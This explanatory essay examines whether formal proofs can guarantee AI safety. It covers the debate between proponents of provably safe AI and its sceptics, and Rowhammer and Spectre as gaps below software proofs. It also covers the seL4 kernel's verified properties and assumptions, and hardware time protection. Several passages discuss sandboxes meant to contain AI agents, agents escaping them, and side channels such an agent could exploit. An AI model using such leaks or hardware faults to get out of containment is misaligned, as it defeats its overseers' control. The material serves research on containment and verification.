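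Omohundro recognises that an adversary may act on a layer deeper than the one a model covers. Mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, for example, but those models fail if someone has tampered with the steel during manufacture. He concludes that formal models must include possible weaknesses in their own assumptions. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), *Provably Safe AI*, he adds that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. For the most critical systems, he would have that class include every agent that obeys the laws of physics.

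### What has to be true

Proofs that reach down to the physics require a physical model that covers everything an attacker could exploit. Omohundro argues that physicists already know the fundamental laws such a model needs. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who holds that established theory accounts for all everyday phenomena at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts and away from extreme gravity. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts, so a memory chip is well inside this range.

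Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, however, that even a perfect model of physical dynamics is not enough, because safety also depends on starting conditions that physics alone does not supply. For example, how a particular memory chip behaves depends partly on where its microscopic defects are.

Models of Rowhammer have improved, but they do not yet provide the guarantee that Omohundro wants. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) reports that a leading model predicted mostly one-to-zero flips when the rows on both sides of a cell were active, while real chips consistently showed flips in both directions. New simulations produced flips in both directions once they included the unequal distances between the cell and its neighbours' wires and the uneven distribution of electron-trapping defects. Researchers discovered the error by testing chips, since nothing in the earlier model revealed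 it.

Bai and colleagues have since described Rowhammer and two related effects with a single physical model. They calibrated its baseline against average measurements from about 700,000 devices, but in their simulations the charge a cell loses varies by orders of magnitude with the position of a single defect. They caution that matching the average does not establish when the first cells will fail. A guarantee has to cover the weakest cell in the chip, so an accurate model of the average cell is not enough.

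The chip must also match the model. *HammerSim* (2026) introduces a simulator for studying Rowhammer on a complete computer, and notes that earlier statistical models of manufacturing variation did not cover Rowhammer. The simulator estimates bit flips from probability distributions, which helps researchers compare defences but does not certify an individual chip. An attacker could also alter the chip deliberately. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a published attack that hides a tiny extra component in a chip to open a back door later. They propose protected manufacturing, records of where each chip has been, and designs that are easier to inspect.

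Finally, the proofs have to require a practical amount of computation. Dalrymple and colleagues name the immense computation needed as one of the main obstacles to models derived from physics. They suggest combining approximate models of different parts, much as scientists describe a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Omohundro adds that a proof need not simulate every movement. For a weight on a spring, conservation of energy limits how far the weight can travel, however long it swings. A similar bound on the charge a cell can lose would be enough, if researchers could prove one for every cell.

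AI has made software proofs much cheaper to produce, as Google DeepMind's work on Signal showed. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a similar project, in which two companies set out to verify how WireGuard, networking software in the Linux kernel, establishes a secure connection. One company uses language models and Lean. But *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* warns that hardening existing software at scale would be very expensive. Physical devices add the cost of measuring and inspecting hardware, which better theorem provers do not remove.

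Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed a much simpler test of physical proofs, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In the discussion that followed, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a sceptic of the broader programme, bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that it would fail. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has produced a formally verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. If somebody has, experts get another year to try to pick the lock. The supporter later put the chance of meeting the deadline below 10 per cent, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months.

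## The case that the gap defeats strong guarantees

Sceptics of provable safety accept that formal verification removes mistakes from software, and they want engineers to keep using it. But they doubt that it can guarantee how a machine will behave in the physical world, whether the proof starts from a stated model or from the laws of physics. Dickson (2024) argues this from engineering practice in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues it from software testing in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million developers use. He works at the AI company Anthropic but was giving his personal views.

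### What the Mars landing proof left out

A proof applies fully specified rules to symbols. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology offer no complete set of such rules, so a proof can only cover a simplified model of a machine. He adds that a proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a great deal of money, so some proofs of this kind should already exist if they were practical. He knew of none for any engineered system. In the online discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed that this absence is some evidence of difficulty. But he thinks the past is a poor guide because AI is making proofs easier to produce and will make attackers more capable.

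Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked part of its landing system with a verification tool called PropCheck. Unlike a simulation, which follows only some of the paths a design could take, PropCheck examines every state the design can reach, so it can rule out design errors for all permitted inputs. But the check did not show that the rover would land safely, or even that its computer would keep working if it had a short circuit or a defective transistor. Dickson describes the verified part as software, although PropCheck is a tool for digital circuit designs. A proof about either would not cover physical faults in the transistors.

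About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk to programming. On those figures, perfect software would lower a mission's chance of failure from about 50 per cent to about 40. These are averages for accidents, whereas an attacker could concentrate on whatever a proof left out.

Dickson accepts that engineers can estimate the remaining risks, but he objects to calling those estimates guarantees. He understands most advocates to be promising failure rates of effectively zero. Tegmark comes close to promising this in a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, where he says he wants harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics". Dalrymple and colleagues ask for less, since their definition accepts a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. Defenders of GS AI therefore replied that Dickson had criticised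 the most ambitious version and assumed that the others were the same. The reply answers his point about zero failure rates, but a proven upper limit would still depend on measured failure rates.

Omohundro offers the world's five million bridges as a counterexample. Engineers build them to precise design rules, and collapses are rare. A theorem prover could certify that a new design follows the rules, and anyone could check the certificate. Another commenter replied that the rules work because designers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to fall could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, which is why he wants proofs against a defined class of attackers. Rowhammer fits the commenter's description well, since the attacking program makes only permitted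 reads.

### How much a model has to include

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a DNA synthesis machine could come with a proof that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Modellers would also need data about the body's starting condition. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would fill 1.4 billion one-terabyte drives.

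Defenders answered that proving a machine cannot make certain listed pathogens does not require such a simulation. Omohundro similarly suggested a machine that accepts only DNA sequences digitally signed by a governing body. This is a weaker guarantee than the one in Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, where an AI would produce only designs proved safe for humans. The proof no longer has to cover biology, because people decide which sequences are safe. It has to show that the machine enforces their decision, so it depends on the chip that checks the signature.

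Software has a version of the same problem. One commenter imagined a program that exchanges ordinary messages with other computers, in a sequence that triggers an unknown flaw in an old database server. Programmers can prove that their program does what they intend, but to prove that it harms nothing else, they would need a description of every system it might reach, including the flaws nobody has found. For a program in a sandbox, those systems include the processor and memory it runs on.

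Modellers must also choose a level of detail. In 2024 a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro cited this as a failure that better design might have prevented. A sceptic asked how anyone could prove that a ship will keep its power. The task is hopeless at the level of basic physics and trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail, and no level in between is obviously the right one. Omohundro replied that proofs cannot prevent physical failures, but they can put limits on how likely failures are and how much damage they do.

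A proof that started from fundamental physics would avoid that choice, if engineers could connect physics to the levels above. Another critic said that engineers mostly don't make that connection. They take measurements at the higher level, use approximations that suit one application, and build in large safety margins for effects they cannot model. The critic argued that someone who knew only quantum theory and had never seen ice could not work out how water freezes under pressure. A commenter who had worked on molecular simulations disagreed in part, arguing that known physics would give the right freezing point with unlimited computing power, and that scientists generally know what each approximation leaves out. Even so, the commenter probably agreed with the critic about formal verification. Memory research so far fits the critic's account better, because researchers found the error in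 a leading model of Rowhammer only by testing real chips.

Dickson asks how, even with a proof about a physical machine, a buyer would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. To find out, an inspector might need the full design and permission to take the machine apart, which creates security risks of its own. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the hardware at all.

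Dickson expected AI to help with proofs long before it helped with models and measurements. Proofs have advanced quickly. Tegmark reported in November 2025, in another talk called *Provably Safe AI*, that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. AI systems writing verified programs from scratch succeeded 82 per cent of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27 per cent in Lean. These results concern software, where the specification and the rules of the language are already in symbols.

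### From properties to reality

Hatfield-Dodds separates four levels: properties, which should always or never be true; a specification, which describes what the system does; an implementation, which does it; and reality, which is what people actually care about. He considers each gap between levels a substantial difficulty for formal methods.

The desired property of a sandbox might be that an AI agent inside it never learns another program's secrets. The specification is a set of access rules, and the implementation is the kernel code that enforces them. A refinement proof can show that the code follows the rules, but not that the rules are enough to protect the secrets or that the chip runs the code without leaking them. Spectre exploited both gaps, because the rules did not cover timing and the chip's timing depended on secrets.

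Hatfield-Dodds told supporters of adding a world model, "You haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing the dangers and asking directly why each would or would not be a problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues would also start with such a list, so the disagreement is about how much a proof adds to it. Once a threat model includes an attacker who can measure timing, a proof can cover every possible input, while tests can cover only a sample. If nobody thinks to include timing, both the proof and the tests miss the leak. Proof is therefore most useful when failures tend to come from unexamined cases inside the model rather than from things the model omits.

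Hatfield-Dodds also considers large neural networks far too big for verification tools, even ignoring the rounding in computer arithmetic. Omohundro largely concedes this for transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, and would instead apply the proofs to "gatekeepers" between the network and its actions. Hatfield-Dodds likes the related idea of using AI to write verified software. But he doubts that such software will match neural networks at what they do best, so he expects people will still have to deal with the networks' risks.

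In an earlier comment, collected in *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, Hatfield-Dodds offered $1,000 to anyone who could prove how much a small change to an image can alter the answer of a network that reads handwritten digits. He called this far easier than proving an advanced AI safe. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, accused him of attacking a strawman. She wanted theorems from a general theory with stated assumptions about the world, such as that distant events have little effect on one another. Hatfield-Dodds apologised for being unclear and agreed that formal specification is valuable, though "only as good as the assumptions". Kosoy then said they probably disagreed more in degree than in kind.

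### The record of cryptography

Cryptographers have been proving systems secure for decades, and their experience shows how such proofs fail. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, feared that people would accept an AI design as safe and later discover that the proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of safety. He said this happens often in cryptography, where researchers needed decades to define ideas that seem much simpler than safety from AI. He added that his experience in the field was more than ten years old.

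For example, researchers proved in the 2000s that the handshake in WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, keeps its session key secret and confirms the identity of both devices. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset a counter that must never repeat and exposed some of the device's traffic. The attack violated neither of the proved properties, and the proof did not rule it out because the underlying model did not describe when a device installs its key.

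Manufacturers could fix that flaw with a software update. A flaw in a chip's circuits may be permanent, so designers of verified hardware have fewer chances to correct a bad definition.

Some definitions may be impossible to write. Dai's earlier *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* considers the hope that sufficiently strong computer security would make an AI's goals irrelevant. He imagined an AI using a convincing but false argument to persuade someone in an impregnable fortress to give up their own goals. He could not see how to define whether that person is still secure without referring to their goals. This difficulty affects proofs about people much more than proofs about memory chips, for which "a read changes no data" is already a usable specification.

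Omohundro agrees that nobody has yet worked out which classes of attack the proofs should cover, and wants researchers to start now. He also criticizes cryptographers for settling for too little. Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that people believe, but have not proved, to be hard, while schemes with unconditional proofs are rarely used.

### Narrower goals

Some supporters of guarantees accept much of this criticism and choose smaller targets. One proposal from 2024 is for a self-driving car that does not cause accidents. It combines a verified operating-system kernel, measured failure rates for the sensors, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formal driving rules, such as keeping a safe distance and giving way. A neural network could still drive the car, but simple verified code would block any action that broke the rules.

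Even this claim was too broad. The proposal originally said that if every car followed the rules, a car would have an accident only when its sensors were wrong. Critics brought up slippery roads and pedestrians who step out unexpectedly. The revised version says only that the car will not cause accidents, and lists exceptions, including lightning and meteors. Its title now qualifies safety with "modulo assumptions", meaning safety if the listed assumptions hold. One critic suggested that researchers measure their progress by how much they can shorten the list.

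Supporters of this approach want to treat computer security in the same way. Their examples of narrow goals include code without memory errors and systems that resist Spectre-type attacks or Rowhammer. They argue that engineers can work on these without first stopping people from being fooled into giving away passwords. A chip also suits formal methods better than a city street or a human body, because people designed it and have its plans. Dickson's examples from biology are therefore weak evidence about chips, but his points about defective transistors and about matching a device to its proof apply directly.

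Hatfield-Dodds agrees that formal guarantees suit closed, well-understood domains. He complains that advocates point to those domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but then argue that the work is important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He acknowledges that the two arguments often come from different advocates. He turned down an invitation to co-author the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI because he thought it was too enthusiastic about formal verification and too dismissive of other methods.

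### The bet on an unpickable lock

A mechanical lock is about as narrow as a physical goal can be, and Hatfield-Dodds called a provably unpickable one "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". Omohundro declined to bet, saying only that such projects should happen and that he saw no huge barriers. His co-author Goldhaber accepted, risking $1,000 to win $10,000, which means he breaks even if his chance of winning is about 9 per cent.

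Goldhaber would have accepted a single prototype, but Hatfield-Dodds wanted three matching locks in case someone damaged one while trying to pick it. The proof must cover at least a thousand different keys. Goldhaber wins if experts, who may study the design in advance, make credible attempts on a qualifying lock and fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each side gives half its stake to charity. The team that runs the online forum LessWrong settles disputes.

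Other commenters asked what counts as picking. One asked about unusual custom devices, but ruled out a robot arm that takes the key from its owner's pocket. Another replied that defining picking soundly is a large part of what makes the proof difficult. Omohundro would separate the part of the lock that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that nothing an attacker can reach contains information about the correct key.

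By April 2025 Goldhaber had lowered his estimate to below 10 per cent, but he did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work. By July 2026 nobody in the discussion had reported a qualifying lock, and the bet remained open. Hatfield-Dodds wins if no such lock exists by the end of December.

A win for Hatfield-Dodds would confirm his prediction, but it would be weaker evidence about whether such a lock is possible, because his prediction also allowed for nobody trying to build one. Goldhaber has pointed out that the researchers he knows of did not promise major projects for 2024, and that several planned to wait for better AI tools.

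### Questions of fact that divide the three views

Advocates of stated models, advocates of proofs from physics, and sceptics all accept that a proof depends on its assumptions. They expect different answers to several questions that evidence can help to settle:

- Does a proof about software still protect a system once the software runs on a real chip? The history of verified systems can show whether their failures came from the proved code or from the assumptions beneath it.
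- Can chipmakers state everything that a chip reveals through timing, and build chips that comply? A GS AI guarantee of secrecy needs such a statement. Sceptics expect any list of leaks to be incomplete.
- Can anyone set a dependable limit on the memory errors an attacker can cause? Omohundro expects physics to supply one, while Dickson would call it an estimate.
- Can engineers verify the hardware that checks proofs, and show that a particular device matches its design? Tegmark and Omohundro's plan fails without this. Dalrymple and colleagues could fall back on other layers of defence.
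- Do proofs about neural networks survive rounding errors and flipped bits? The answer matters less to those who would put the proofs on a gatekeeper, although the gatekeeper needs reliable memory too.
- When AI agents have broken out of sandboxes, what let them out? If the causes were mostly ordinary software bugs and mistakes in configuration, proofs could prevent many escapes even on leaky chips. If the agents exploited hardware, the sceptics' case is stronger.

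## Does a proof about software carry over to the chip? The seL4 kernel

The seL4 kernel is the best-documented test of whether a proof about software still protects a system on a real chip. Its developers publish the code, the proofs and a list of what the proofs assume, and they report the security faults they find. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning it does only the work that requires full control of the machine and leaves file storage, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. Heiser works at UNSW Sydney, where the team that created the kernel is now based. Some commercial electric cars run seL4. In 2021 the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers at a conference to take over a drone that used it, and nobody succeeded.

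### What the proofs establish

The central theorem is functional correctness, which means that the C code matches the abstract specification. Klein and colleagues first proved it in 2009. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never reads beyond the end of an array, and never lets an attacker redirect its execution. The first version of the proof took 11 person-years and used 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of C.

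Code can follow a bad specification perfectly, so the developers also proved two security properties of the specification. Integrity means no program can change data without permission. Confidentiality means no program can read data without permission, or infer it through any channel that the model includes. According to Heiser, combining these proofs with the proof of functional correctness extends both properties to the C code.

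The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* explains that the developers have since removed that assumption for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V chips. They use an automatic tool to prove that the compiled program behaves as the C code does.

Each proof applies only to particular versions of the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists a proof of functional correctness for 64-bit x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers and servers, but no proof of either security property. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the verification work, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm only in August 2026 (Proofcraft, 2026). All the proofs assume that the kernel runs on a single processor core, although most modern chips have several.

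### What the proofs assume

The seL4 developers list seven assumptions. Six of them support every proof, and one supports only the proof of confidentiality.

| Subject | What the developers assume | Proofs that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct | All |
| Hardware | The chip works as the model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it | All |
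| Cache and address translation | The assembly code manages both correctly, and neither changes what the kernel does | All |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines put the kernel into a correct starting state | All |
| Virtual memory | The developers have found every condition needed for memory to behave normally while the kernel runs | All |
| Direct memory access | Devices that reach memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly | All |
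| Side channels | The hardware model includes every relevant channel through which information can flow | Confidentiality |

Virtual memory keeps programs out of each other's memory and the kernel's. The developers proved that the kernel manages it correctly, but virtual memory also affects how the kernel accesses its own memory. They worked out by hand which conditions make this access safe and proved that the kernel meets them. The proof checker cannot detect a missing condition.

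The assumption about direct memory access matters for AI because a graphics processor normally fetches its data this way. A faulty or hostile device could overwrite the kernel, so the developers say that anyone relying on the proofs must also verify the drivers that control such devices. Many computers have a hardware unit that limits which memory a device can reach, but none of the verified configurations covers it.

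The developers write of the assumption about side channels, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers storage channels inside the kernel, where one program leaves information in a place that another can read. The seL4 Foundation says users have to deal with timing channels empirically. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes work on a proof about timing, which was still under way in June 2026.

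### Where faults have appeared

seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports two faults that affected verified configurations. In one, the kernel skipped a check before an operation on the cache, and a program with enough permissions could crash the whole system. In the other, the kernel did not keep one processor register properly separate when it switched between programs. The Foundation rates the first fault critical and the second medium. It explains that the proofs missed them because they treat cache maintenance and context switching as assumptions.

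The same release fixed a worse fault, which let an attacker run code with the kernel's full privileges. It affected only unverified versions for x86 chips. For the next release, 17.0.0, the developers audited code that the proofs do not cover in verified configurations. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they thank the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the problems they fixed.

In an earlier case, the hardware model was incomplete. In 2012 a team finished the first confidentiality proof for seL4, after three and a half person-years of work. The team warned in writing that the proof could miss a channel in some part of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month a colleague, Anna Lyons, found such a channel on the type of chip the proof covered. The kernel failed to clear a small piece of processor state when it switched programs, so one program could conceivably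 have used it to signal to another. The model left out this state because the kernel didn't use it. Toby Murray, who worked on the proof, and van Oorschot describe the case in *BP* (2018).

None of these faults contradicts a theorem about seL4. That is partly because the audit for release 17.0.0 concentrated on code outside the proofs. But a fault that did contradict a theorem would attract wide attention, and many people have had a reason to look for one. Even so, the theorems did not protect users from crashes caused by the cache fault.

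### Why refinement preserves some properties and not others

The side-channel assumption affects only confidentiality because secrecy differs mathematically from most other properties. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) describe this difference precisely in *Hyperproperties*.

They represent one run of a system as a trace, the sequence of states the system passes through. A system T is the set of all its possible traces, and a trace property P is the set of all acceptable traces. T satisfies P if every trace of T is in P, written T ⊆ P. One of their examples is the rule that a system never writes to the network after reading a file. Anyone who sees a complete run can tell whether it broke the rule, without knowing about other runs.

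Let M be the set of traces that the model allows, and C the set of traces that the chip can produce. A function α translates a chip trace into the model's terms, for example by leaving out the contents of the cache. The chip refines the model if α(C) ⊆ M. If the model also satisfies P, then

α(C) ⊆ M ⊆ P

and so the chip satisfies P too. Whatever the model never does, the chip never does. Functional correctness carries over in this way, and so does integrity, because a single run is enough to show that a program changed data without permission.

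Secrecy is different because we cannot check it from a single run. If a program prints a zero, we can tell whether it leaked a secret only by knowing what it would have printed if the secret had been different. Clarkson and Schneider call a property of this kind a hyperproperty. Formally, it is a set **H** of acceptable systems, and T satisfies it if T ∈ **H**. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because it compares runs that have different secrets.

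A refinement of a system can violate a hyperproperty that the original system satisfies. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines which. This system satisfies the policy that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret. A system that always outputs the secret bit is a refinement of it, because it does nothing that the first system could not do, but it reveals the secret every time.

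Refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are subset-closed, meaning that if a system satisfies the property, so does any system with only some of its traces. Observational determinism, a strict form of noninterference, is subset-closed. It requires that any two runs that look the same to an unauthorised observer at the start continue to look the same. Generalised noninterference, a looser form, is not subset-closed, because it requires only that everything an observer might see is possible whatever the secret is, and removing a trace can remove one of those possibilities. To carry over from the specification to the C code, the seL4 security proofs needed a form of noninterference that refinement preserves.

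An average that holds for a model can also fail to hold for a chip that refines it. Suppose a model allows nine runs that take one second and one that takes a minute, so the mean is 6.9 seconds. A chip that produces only the slow run still refines the model, because the model allows that run, but the chip's mean is a minute. The quantitative guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want for AI also describe many runs together. If their world model allows several probability distributions, a limit on the chance of harm has to hold for each, because the real system may follow the worst one.

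### A worked example with one secret bit

Suppose a program holds one secret bit and always outputs 0. The model records the secret and the output, in that order, so it has two traces:

M = {(0, 0), (1, 0)}

On the chip, the program takes one clock cycle if the secret is 0 and two if it is 1. With the number of cycles added as a third entry, the chip's traces are

C = {(0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 2)}

The function α deletes the third entry. Then α(C) = M, so the chip refines the model. The trace property "the output is always 0" holds for the model and therefore for the chip.

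Write obs(t) for what an unauthorised observer sees in the trace t. The program has no public input, so noninterference requires that

obs(t) = obs(t′) for all traces t and t′ of the system.

In the model, the observer sees only the output. Both traces show 0, so noninterference holds. On the chip, an observer with a clock sees the output and the time. The traces then show (0, 1) and (0, 2), so noninterference fails and the observer learns the secret from a single run.

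Observational determinism doesn't help here. A refinement that removes traces preserves it, but the chip has as many traces as the model, and an observer can see more in each one.

The modeller could add time to the model as a range, allowing one or two cycles for either secret:

A = {(0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 2), (1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 2)}

Every trace of the chip is in A, so the chip also refines this model. Under generalised noninterference, A is secure, because both times are possible with either secret. But the chip is not secure, so a proof about A would mislead anyone who applied it to the chip. Under observational determinism, A fails, so the verifier could not complete the proof. This is safer, because the verifier would discover the problem. For a proof to succeed and hold for the chip, the time must not depend on the secret in either the model or the chip. For example, the program could always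 take two cycles in both.

Verifiers often prove secrecy by running two copies of a system side by side. Clarkson and Schneider show that this turns a comparison of two runs into a trace property of the pair, which ordinary methods can handle. In the example, one copy holds a 0, the other holds a 1, and the verifier checks that they never look different. On the chip they look different after one cycle, because one copy has finished and the other hasn't, but they never do in the model without time. The proof covers only the observations included in the model.

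### Added observations and added state changes

Spectre lets an attacker observe timing, which the model leaves out. Registers and memory keep their correct values, so α(C) ⊆ M remains true, and seL4's functional correctness and integrity still hold. But its confidentiality proof doesn't protect against an attacker who can measure time.

In April 2018, the developers added defences against Meltdown and Spectre to the kernel's x86 version, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* (2018). The x86 version has no confidentiality proof for the attacks to undermine, but its users still had secrets to protect.

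A leak can also lead to damage that looks like a failure of integrity. If a program in a sandbox learns an administrator's password, it may be able to log in and alter data it was not meant to change. The integrity theorem still holds, because the kernel enforces its rules, which let an administrator change the data. Someone who relies on integrity to contain an AI agent therefore has to consider which secrets the agent could use.

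Rowhammer adds a state change. In the example, if the chip stores the output in memory and Rowhammer flips the bit before anyone reads it, the chip can produce a run with secret 0 and output 1. The model has no such run, so α(C) ⊆ M is false. Every conclusion about the chip, whether about single runs or pairs of runs, depended on that premise, so the proofs no longer support any of them.

Heiser says that if someone can make the hardware misbehave, as in Rowhammer, "all bets are off". The seL4 developers give another example, a cosmic ray that changes memory, and point out that traditional testing does not help against that either.

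This distinction applies to other faults too. The uncleared processor state that Lyons found added an observation, although it had nothing to do with timing. A device that overwrites the kernel adds a state change, while one that only reads memory it should not access and passes on the contents adds an observation.

### Whether a short list of assumptions is a gain

The seL4 developers say assumptions "are not limitations or problems". A proof lets someone who wants to trust a kernel concentrate on a few small, specific assumptions instead of examining many thousands of lines of code. The developers also think verifiers could in principle remove all the assumptions on the current list, since other research groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management. Some assumption about the physical world would always remain.

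Testing also relies on assumptions, as Dalrymple and colleagues argued. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of fuzzing, which tests a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Concluding from fuzzing that a program has no memory errors requires assuming that the program will never reach a state in use that it didn't reach in testing. That assumption is almost certainly false for any program of realistic size.

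However, Murray and van Oorschot also argue that proofs are a brittle form of assurance, because their assumptions are rigid. For example, seL4's confidentiality theorem requires users to turn off interrupt delivery to programs. An interrupt is a signal that a device sends when it needs attention, and without interrupts a driver has to keep checking the device. Some users would accept a small leak through interrupts if the kernel still kept programs out of each other's memory. The theorem doesn't apply to their systems, although a slightly different theorem might. In 2018 nobody had proved one, and it was unclear how much work it would take.

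seL4's list of assumptions is short, but one of them, that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, covers the processor's behaviour. Murray and van Oorschot examined one such model, which defines a 32-bit Arm instruction set in about 7,000 lines. Arm's manual leaves some results unknown and allows them to vary over time, but the model treats each of them as the same fixed value. Someone could therefore prove that an instruction always gives the same unknown result, which need not be true of any real chip. Murray and van Oorschot think this error probably does no harm to the isolation proofs based on the model, but they could find it only by reading the definitions very carefully.

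Few users will do that. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. In February 2018 Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free". The project's own explanation, which contains no such claim, was near the top of the results for "seL4 proofs".

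Changes made to enable a proof can introduce new weaknesses. The developers gave seL4 a new scheduler, the part that decides which program runs next, so that they could prove the absence of storage channels. They noted that the new scheduler might create timing channels, which the proof would not reveal.

The faults of 2026 support the developers' claim that the list shows where to look. Both faults in verified configurations involved operations that the proofs assume to be correct, and the later audit targeted code that the proofs do not cover. But the cache fault was present in every earlier version of the kernel, which has been open source since 2014. Publishing the assumption let people check it, but for years nobody did so thoroughly enough to find the fault.

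Murray and van Oorschot ask whether a proof loses all its value when one assumption from a long list fails. The answer depends partly on whether the failure allows state to be observed or changed. The side-channel assumption is false on almost any modern chip, but seL4's users still have good reason to rely on its integrity proof. If memory can change without a write, they have no such proof to rely on until someone proves a new theorem that allows for the change. Berger and Naseredini proved such a theorem for programs whose protected data no disturbance can reach.

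How much brittleness matters therefore depends partly on how much work it takes to prove a new theorem. seL4's first confidentiality proof took years of skilled labour, which made variants for different users hard to justify. Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal suggest that AI can now produce such variants with much less labour. But a version of seL4's theorems that tolerated flipped bits would also need a limit on how many bits can flip and where, which can't be derived from the kernel's code.

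## Can timing leaks be written into a contract between hardware and software?

Hardware security researchers want specifications to cover timing, which the model behind seL4's confidentiality proof leaves out. They propose a hardware–software contract, a precise statement of what a chip may reveal or do beyond its instruction set. Chip designers would have to meet it, and programmers could rely on it in proofs.

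Researchers have developed two kinds of contract. One lets the operating system divide up or erase a chip's hidden state, so that one program's activity cannot change another's speed. The other lists what each instruction may reveal, so that programmers can keep secrets away from the instructions that leak.

### Time protection

Operating systems already keep programs out of each other's memory. In 2019, Ge, Yarom and colleagues argued that operating systems should similarly provide time protection, which stops activity in one security domain (one or more programs that the security policy treats as a unit) from affecting how fast another runs. The researchers built the necessary mechanisms into an experimental version of seL4.

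Suppose an operating system forbids two programs, T and S, from communicating, but runs them in turn on one processor. T changes what the caches hold at the start of S's turn by reading more or less of its own memory. S's own reads are then faster or slower, so S can infer what T did.

The operating system can prevent this in the larger caches outside the processor core by dividing them, a technique called cache colouring. These caches place data according to its physical address, so the system gives T and S addresses that never compete for the same place. Colouring does not work for the small caches, branch predictors and similar parts inside the core, which mostly use virtual addresses that overlap between programs. The operating system has to flush these parts, resetting them to fixed contents, whenever it switches domains.

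A flush can leak too, because the data cache must first write any changed data back to memory, which takes longer if T changed more data. The operating system therefore pads each switch by waiting until a fixed time, late enough for the slowest possible flush, before it lets S run. Heiser, Murray and Klein, in *Towards Provable Timing-Channel Prevention*, put the overhead at about 30 microseconds per switch, when each domain runs for milliseconds at a time.

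### What ordinary processors were missing

Time protection needs hardware that can divide or flush everything that affects speed. According to Sison, Ge found that the x86 chips and both Arm platforms in the study lacked commands to flush many parts of the core. In some cases software could not switch those parts off either, so some timing channels were impossible to close. The x86 chips could flush the core's small caches only by flushing every cache, which takes milliseconds. No platform had a hardware feature for waiting until a fixed time, although waiting in software worked well in tests.

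Intel later added a command to flush the small data cache on some processors, and controls for branch prediction to defend against Spectre. Heiser and colleagues found the controls insufficient. They also could not close the channels through prefetchers, which load data that is likely to be needed soon. They concluded in 2020 that no existing processor architecture could support full time protection.

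The researchers had no solution for memory bandwidth. Programs on different cores share a connection to memory, and one can slow another down by using more of it. Intel's limits on each core's share were only approximate. They therefore restricted their threat model to systems where only one core runs while sensitive code executes, all cores belong to the same domain, or deliberate leaks between cores do not matter. Their example of the last case is a virtual machine in the cloud that could send its secrets out over the network anyway. An AI agent in a sandbox without network access would not fit that case.

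Research hardware now supplies the missing features for a single core. The seL4 researchers at UNSW Sydney work with ETH Zürich on Cheshire, a platform that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. Its added fence.t instruction flushes all the hidden state inside the core, then waits until a time the operating system has set. Cheshire also has a large cache the operating system can divide into partitions of different sizes and flush one at a time. Experiments on an earlier RISC-V processor showed that a complete flush of the core adds little circuitry or delay.

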